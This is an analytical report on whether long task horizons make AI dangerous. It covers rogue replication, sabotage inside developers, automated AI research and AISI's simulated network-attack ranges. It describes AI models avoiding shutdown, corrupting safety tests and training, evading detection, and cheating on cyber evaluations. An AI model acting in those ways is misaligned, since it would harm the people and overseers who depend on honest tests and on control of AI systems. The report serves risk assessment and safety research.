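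Even a perfect measurement showing that a model can complete multi-day tasks would not settle whether it is dangerous. Some harms require sustained work, but the ability to sustain it is not enough on its own to cause any harm. That ability does change the kind of evidence a developer needs to argue that the model is safe. For sabotage, Anthropic expects that a safety argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations" while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would probably also need to monitor its models, restrict what they can access, and show that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

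### Four threat models

Evaluators usually apply this argument to a particular threat model, a description of how an AI system could cause serious harm. Endurance matters in different ways for the four below. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* refers to challenging research projects that take months. The other times in the table are rough guesses to give a sense of scale.

| Threat model | Work involved | Rough human time |
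|---|---|---|
| Extended cyberattack | Entering a well-defended network and reaching a target inside it | Days to weeks |
| Rogue replication | Obtaining money and computers, running copies, avoiding shutdown | Weeks to set up, then constant upkeep |
| Automated AI research | Choosing, running and interpreting experiments that improve models | Months per project |
| Sabotage inside a developer | Corrupting training, safety tests or security unnoticed | Minutes for one change, perhaps months for a lasting effect |

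#### Extended cyberattack

An attacker who fails can often try another target. If a model has a 14% chance of breaking into any one company, and its chances at different companies are independent, an attacker who tries ten has a 78% chance of at least one success. The model could therefore be dangerous while its 50% horizon is still much shorter than the attack. The real chance is probably lower than 78%, though, because companies often use the same defences, and a model that can't get past them at one company may fail everywhere.

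A human attacker can also plan the operation and give the model separate pieces of it. For both reasons, a time horizon measured on general software tasks predicts cyber risk poorly, so evaluators run dedicated tests on simulated networks.

#### Rogue replication

METR uses "rogue replication" for a model's ability to acquire and keep the resources it needs to run independently of people, and to prevent them from shutting it down. METR expects this to require much more reliability than benchmark tasks do, since law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would be trying to stop the model. A copy with a 90% chance of surviving each week would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a year, compared with 59% for a copy with a 99% chance each week.

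Copying makes long-term survival easier. A population of agents can persist even if most of them fail, as long as each one sets up more than one working copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. The task to measure would then be setting up one new copy, which takes much less time than surviving for a year. But copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so a company that learns to detect one could probably detect many.

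#### Automated AI research

People worry that AI could compress years of AI research into months. The research would not harm anyone directly, but the faster pace would leave less time to prepare for every other threat. METR's 2025 evaluation set its threshold for concern at AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast.

METR argued that a tenfold speedup would require agents to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. If an engineer needs an hour to write a piece of code and more than six minutes to check an AI's version, the engineer can't work ten times as fast even if the AI writes instantly. People can skip most of the checking only if agents are reliable over long stretches of work, which is why time horizons are relevant.

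Smaller speedups are possible with agents that can only complete much shorter tasks. An engineer who takes 20 minutes to check an hour's worth of code could work three times as fast with an agent that never does more than an hour of human work unsupervised.

#### Sabotage inside a developer

The sabotage threat model concerns AI models that a developer relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive systems. Such an AI could corrupt the training of its successors, or the evidence that people use to judge their safety. Altering one file of test results might take a person minutes, which is well within the time horizon of any leading model. Lasting damage is probably harder, because the change would have to survive code review, later training and scrutiny by many people. Anthropic sets its threshold for this threat at only "moderate" capacity for autonomous work and subterfuge.

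Anthropic has used models' limited ability to complete long tasks to argue that this risk is small. In 2025 it judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited models' "limited capabilities in long-horizon software tasks" as part of its case. That month it released Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, so longer horizons may not have been the reason.

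### METR's 20-hour limit

In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a specific time horizon below which it considered two of these threats, rogue replication and automated AI research, unlikely. It left out sabotage, partly because it found it hard to decide which kinds to cover.

The evaluation looked ahead six months because a developer can run dangerous models internally before releasing them. METR resampled its data to get plausible ranges for the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons and for the new model's horizon. It then moved the starting point back 60 days, in case OpenAI already had a similar model internally by then, and projected each combination forward. The 97.5th percentile of the results for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of this projection would stay below 20 hours.

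METR judged whether a 20-hour horizon was enough for catastrophe by considering what a model with that horizon would still fail to do. It would fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a video game after only playing it, or running a language model on a system that keeps working when hardware fails. METR had built early versions of two other tasks that would take a person more than 20 hours: a program that recommends when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. Codex-Max failed all five of its attempts at each. METR also expected that the tasks the projected model could complete 80% of the time would be only about a quarter as long as those it could complete half the time, so it would fail day-long tasks more than a fifth of the time.

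METR then argued that agents do worse in real settings than on its tasks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long coding problems, yet made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore treated benchmark horizons as rough upper limits on real ability.

This reasoning supports a conclusion only about models with time horizons below 20 hours. It does not identify a horizon at which catastrophe becomes possible, and METR did not claim that it did. Public models with 27-hour horizons are outside the range that METR judged safe on these grounds. They may be further outside it than the seven-hour difference suggests, because the 27-hour figure comes from harder tasks than METR used in 2025.

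The margin also shrank faster than expected. METR's 13-hour figure was close to a worst case for OpenAI's models in April 2026, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. The confidence interval for that estimate extended to 66 hours, so METR could not have confidently said that the model was under 20 hours.

METR had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 a few months earlier, but in a later summary of that work it described the limit as an amount of improvement. METR said further development was unlikely to be dangerous if it added no more ability than the step from o3 to GPT-5. METR dropped this approach because it is circular. A forecast that a developer's next models will be safe is of little use if it applies only when those models aren't much more capable.

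Both assessments depended partly on OpenAI. METR relied on the company's statements about how it had trained the model, without verifying them. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the Codex-Max report, and METR warned readers not to treat that report as robust oversight.

### From task lengths to effects

Anthropic once tied a step in its policy to task length. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Reaching it called for more testing and preparation but didn't automatically require stronger safeguards. On METR's scale, the 50% horizon of leading models rose from two hours in April 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026. The checkpoint worked as an early warning, but leading models had passed the whole range within 16 months of that version taking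 effect.

Other policies mention long autonomous work without giving a number of hours. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, lists "long-range autonomy" as a research category, meaning an ability that the company studies but has not given a formal threshold. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes autonomous operation and long-term planning among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for systemic risks.

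#### OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity

OpenAI calls its highest formal threshold for cyberattack capabilities Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to meet it. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

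The second condition requires endurance, because a person who supplies only a goal leaves every intermediate step to the model. But a model could meet the first condition through many separate discoveries, none of which has to take long. The threshold therefore covers dangerous models that a measure of endurance alone would miss.

In early August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached this level. By September it had concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

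#### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 doesn't use task length for AI research either. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if there were a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

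- Progress is at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research.
- The automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Twice as fast" means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better methods make it three times as effective, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 81-fold.

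Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, partly because competitors might carry on. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models systematically for misalignment, and publish risk reports that outside experts review. Some further commitments depend on what competitors do. For example, if Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

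### METR's assessment inside Anthropic

A threshold based on the pace of progress requires evidence from inside the company. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) had already proposed combining capability tests and extrapolation with evidence of real-world effects and information from developers. In November 2026, METR published the most detailed assessment of this kind so far, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

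METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free AI usage for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main findings:

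| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast is progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| How fast are scores rising on Anthropic's combined benchmark index? | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does the index result depend on the analysis? | Alternatives range from 1.1 to 2.9 times |
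| What if the comparison includes other developers' models? | 1.4 times |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty |

Part of the acceleration measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The time horizons of public models can therefore lag behind those of the models a developer's own researchers are using.

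METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". This finding is the most useful for judging the argument from endurance, because progress seems to have roughly doubled while people still directed the most important work, so AI had a large effect without full autonomy. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of such an effect. It also criticised the report's staff survey for its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

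#### The redacted evidence

Outsiders cannot check METR's central conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. The removed evidence included estimates of how quickly training methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's reason for removing it was that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not have settled the question.

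The assessment is still more informative than Anthropic's own statements would be. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies have provided most of the available information about the technology and its risks. METR could disclose that Anthropic made redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

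#### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, published the same week as METR's findings, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

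*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold it defined. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument is reasonable but unproven. METR's 80% estimate is enough for the second part of Anthropic's definition, which requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the acceleration. The first part is less certain, because the estimated acceleration of 1.9 times is just short of a doubling and its interval extends well to either side. The baseline could also be wrong in either direction. AI was already helping researchers by 2025, which would make the true acceleration larger, but METR warns that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make it smaller.

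#### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speedup of the researchers. In Anthropic's own example, if progress doubles to 81-fold a year while computing power still grows threefold, better methods have to contribute the remaining 27-fold. This would require three years of normal improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3) in a single year.

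Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power is unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much effective labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

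METR's 2025 evaluation placed the danger from automated AI research at a tenfold speedup. But the estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose AI caused all of the acceleration, and leave out the final adjustment. At the low end of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same arithmetic gives a labour speedup of 2.6 times. At the high end, where progress is three times as fast, it gives 25 times.

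Kwa (2026) estimated the speedup from the amount of code produced. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. It also covers an earlier period and only help with coding, so the total speedup by October could be much higher. A speedup of more than twofold is therefore fairly well supported, and a tenfold one is plausible but depends heavily on Cotra's assumptions.

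## Can models carry out a long network attack in tests?

Models can now carry out a long attack on simulated company networks that nobody is actively defending. In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest network so far, and the model reached its goal in all 12 attempts without human help. Until April, no model had finished even AISI's first network, which was small and weakly defended. The tests left out several things that would make a real attack harder and a few that might make it easier.

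### Time horizons on separate hacking tasks

Before models could finish a whole attack, evaluators tested the skills it requires one at a time, on self-contained tasks that suit METR's method.

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to five sets of hacking tasks that would take an expert between half a second and 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a larger 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, which used 291 tasks and had help from ten security professionals. Lyptus found that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% time horizons of about three hours.

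AISI instead reports 80% horizons, measured with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. All three groups also estimated how quickly horizons were growing.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | about 5 months | 5-fold |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 6-fold |
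| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2-fold |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4-fold |

Recent estimates agree fairly well on how fast horizons are growing, but differ widely on how long they are. If the six-minute horizon of July 2025 had doubled every five months, it would have reached about 16 minutes by February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Lyptus's estimate for that model is more than ten times as long.

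Much of the gap between Peters's horizons and METR's for software probably comes from the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. Peters took many of these times from hacking competitions, where the recorded time is that of the first team to solve a problem. A typical expert working alone would need longer, so the tasks look shorter than they are and the horizons come out too low. When a commenter raised this, Peters agreed that it could be a significant reason for the gap. This kind of error need not affect the doubling time.

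AISI's estimate of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is also close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's software results for the same period and 80% threshold.

In the spring of 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both came out well above the 4.7-month trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Because the models almost never failed these tasks, AISI could not tell how far beyond the suite's 12-hour maximum either could go. It also could not say whether the two results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

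Cheating is another source of doubt. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Any cheating that evaluators miss makes the estimated time horizons too long.

### How much does the token budget matter?

On hacking tasks, changing the token budget can affect the time horizon as much as switching to a new model. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens, its 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's recent doubling time, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

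This effect is fairly new. Older models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure, so extra tokens mostly led to more of the same mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed with the models of November 2025. AISI worked with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, and each ran some of its own private tasks with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used software that condensed the earlier record so that a long run still fitted into the model's context.

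The newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, so each equal gain took more tokens than the one before. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the pattern held, raising success by another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase in the budget, to 1.25 billion tokens.

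A single attempt is still cheap. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy tasks to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

Irregular proposes judging the economics of an attack by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. Cost per success is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed. A cost-conscious attacker would choose the budget where cost per success is lowest, and an evaluator who tests with a much smaller budget will underestimate the threat.

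AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models from different years. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so a fixed low cap understates the progress between them. AISI later confirmed that raising the cap changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

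Larger token budgets may help less outside security. AISI notes that METR's results suggest they eventually stop helping on some software engineering tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that hacking tasks give clear feedback. An attempt to get into a system usually either works or doesn't, so an agent with tokens left can try something else when it fails.

### What does a simulated network add?

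Even the hardest of the separate tasks involves one target and a few related skills. In a cyber range, the agent has to move from machine to machine through a simulated company network to reach a goal. Most steps become possible only after earlier ones succeed, and something the agent learned in the first hour may matter much later. If it misunderstands part of the network, it has to notice and go back. A range therefore fits METR's idea of a single long task better than a collection of hacking puzzles does.

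Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded on about 80% of attempts at two kinds of standalone task but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that two later models did much better.

| Model | Separate tasks: network attack | Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | Multi-stage scenarios |
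|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 59% |

Compounding errors explain part of this pattern. A model that succeeds at 79% of steps and cannot repair a failure would complete a 20-step chain about 1% of the time, while one that succeeds at 94% would complete it 29% of the time. Those figures are close to the scenario results for the first two models, although Irregular doesn't give the number of steps and may have changed some tasks between evaluations.

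Compounding errors can't explain the gap in the last row. If GPT-6 Astra's 100% on separate tasks meant that it never failed a step, it should have completed every scenario, but it completed 59%. The scenarios must therefore require something the separate tasks don't measure, such as planning, or contain harder steps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so on most of them it lacked only consistency.

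### AISI's first two ranges

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The second, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. In both, the agent begins with access to the network, and AISI left a weak route for it to find.

AISI's 2026 paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed either range, so the researchers counted the steps each model completed. With ten million tokens on The Last Ones, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, the newest.

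Progress also rose with the logarithm of the token budget, as it did on the separate tasks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model can get this improvement without technical skill, just by spending more on tokens.

In practice, though, finishing the range took a better model, not just more tokens. Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with ten million. If each further tenfold increase had added six more, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps.

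Counting steps also makes a run look closer to the end than it is. The best single run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The last ten steps would therefore take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 for each of the first 22.

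The 14-hour estimate of human time is uncertain. AISI put the figure at 20 hours when it tested Mythos Preview on the same range in April 2026, an unsurprising difference for an expert estimate. By either figure, The Last Ones would take a person roughly two working days, longer than anything in AISI's suite of separate tasks.

#### The first completed attacks

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in three of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps over all ten. That average matched the best single run in the earlier paper. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is still more than halfway.

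AISI then received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved after further training. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the later checkpoint was better on this range. A model with a 45% success rate would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 27% of the time, and in six or more about as often. The results on Cooling Tower are stronger evidence of improvement. The most recent models in the 2026 paper averaged fewer than two of its seven steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but the later checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts.

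In that first failure, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial equipment, so the result doesn't show whether it could attack industrial systems. When each step depends on the one before, getting stuck early can leave a model's later skills untested. This is a reason to test separate skills as well as whole attacks.

AISI also concludes from the two checkpoints that abilities can change noticeably without a new model release. An evaluation of one checkpoint may already be out of date when a company releases the finished model under the same name.

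Neither range had security staff or defensive software, and AISI did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security. The network follows many standard defensive practices and runs automated protection software. Most importantly, AISI did not plant a vulnerable path through the network, so the designers did not know whether an attacker could get through. A model that failed might have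 been facing an impossible task.

The models received only a goal, which was to gain administrator control of the computers in the company's research division. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds the typical running times and costs.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median running time | Median cost |
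|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the testing equipment ended a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra early. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to that run, but the typical run took about three times as long. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failed attempts, so its cost per success should be close to its ordinary cost per run.

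GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An all-or-nothing score can't show how close it came.

#### Twelve successes on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, so it can very likely break this particular network reliably. If its true success rate were 80%, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 7% of the time.

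The 12 attempts are much weaker evidence about other networks, since a model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. A second network of similar quality might have no weakness the model could find, and the model could then fail all 12 attempts there. AISI would learn more from one attempt at each of 12 networks, but at five months per network, that would take a long time.

The result also can't go on METR's scale, because AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Thesis9 objects to coverage that contrasted five hours of AI work with five months of human work. The five months went into building the network, which is different work from attacking it. The 15.4 and 42.6 hours are clock times, so they don't show how long the attack would take a person either.

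The runs do show that models can stay on course through a very long task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times AISI's cap for separate tasks. At the rate it used tokens, the model would have reached that cap after roughly half an hour.

Zorz also reports that the models had mostly applied known methods in earlier ranges, but here they formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. It matters for endurance because a model doing original research can't follow a familiar sequence of steps. It has to remember which ideas it has ruled out and recognise when an approach isn't working. Many runs in other studies failed because the models lacked this kind of judgement.

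#### The conditions of the test

Some of the conditions made Zero Energy easier than a comparable real network, and others made it harder or could have worked either way.

| Condition | Likely effect on difficulty |
|---|---|
| No security staff or AI system responded to alerts | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier |
| One standard Windows protection was off, and software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
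| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| No person guided the models | Harder |

The lack of defenders is probably the test's most important limitation. A 15-hour attack would give a security team a long time to notice something odd and shut the attacker out, and an attacker who has to stay hidden must work more slowly and give up some options. As Thesis9 points out, the test provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone was looking for them.

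The setup error also removed a stage of the attack. AISI had meant the models to start outside the company and first break into its outward-facing machines. Instead, they could reach protected internal systems from the beginning, although they still had no login details. AISI calls this starting from "assumed compromise", meaning that the intruder already has a foothold. The test therefore measured how well models move through a network, without testing whether they can break into it. The Last Ones also gave models access at the start, so the error does little to weaken the comparison between the two ranges. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI will run separate tests for starting outside and starting with a foothold.

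The network's small size makes it harder to attack in some ways and easier in others. A large company has more machines, old systems that nobody maintains and employees who make mistakes, which give an attacker more ways in, but it also has more to search through. Most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. Zero Energy had none, so the models' success there doesn't show how they would do against such services.

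AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human expert steering the model could all have improved them, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The description holds for what the models can do on this range, but it is less convincing for a guarded network. The range had no defenders, so the results may overstate how well the models would do against one.

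#### Safeguards and access

AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse or limit help with hacking. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested. A more permissive version is available only to approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor.

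Switching the safeguards off is the right choice for measuring ability, because AISI can't learn what a model could have done if it refuses. Testing without them also gives some idea of what may become possible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Lyptus's estimate of 5.7 months is within that range. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap is similar for long attacks, which these comparisons did not establish, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy during 2027.

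#### A range that did not last

AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time AISI ran them. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI, which has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

If the leading models complete a range on every run, AISI can use it to compare their costs and speeds but not to find their limits. The range could still separate weaker models, as it did with Sol. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, but until then it is unknown whether Anthropic's or Google's latest models would do as well.

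AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyberattack ability, because the models devised a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, which is consistent with that model's failure on this range.

### Targets that GPT-6 Astra could not break

"Hardened" can describe very different levels of defence, and Irregular found a limit that AISI's range did not reveal. It tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, partly on a suite called FrontierCyber, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Each of the 226 challenges sets a security goal that Irregular can verify, and none has a planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra met 86 of the goals (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol met 34 of them.

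| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. But Irregular concluded that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

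This could be consistent with the result on Zero Energy. A network consists of many products and settings, and an attacker needs only one workable route through them. A single product whose makers have spent years removing flaws may offer no way around its strongest defences. GPT-6 Astra could therefore succeed every time against a carefully built network and still fail against the best-protected individual systems. Irregular's published results cover only GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do better.

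Below the Elite level, Irregular's difficulty ratings are a poor guide to what models find difficult, much as human completion time is in some domains. Sol did slightly better on the challenges Irregular had predicted to be hard than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The Elite rating could be a better guide, since neither model solved any Elite challenge, but a score of zero doesn't show how close a model is to its first success.

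The models improved least at evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed. On Irregular's separate evasion tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 52%, even though Astra more than doubled Sol's score on multi-stage scenarios. A model that succeeds about half the time on these tasks could still get through an unwatched network such as Zero Energy, but it might do much worse where a security team investigates alerts, because any action that gives it away could end the attack.

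## Does success on long tests translate into real attacks?

AI agents have broken into real systems, both in authorised tests and in actual attacks, and some of these operations lasted for days. There is much less evidence that longer time horizons made these operations possible. In most cases, speed, low cost or the number of attempts explains at least as much as longer horizons do. The group behind one espionage campaign kept it running for days, although the best models then had horizons of only a few hours.

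### The missing comparison

To establish the link, researchers would have to show that models with longer horizons cause more successful intrusions, other things being equal. They could test this most directly by giving the same operators several models, with the same scaffold and budget, and counting how many comparable networks the operators break into with each. None of the tests, trials and incident reports below makes this comparison.

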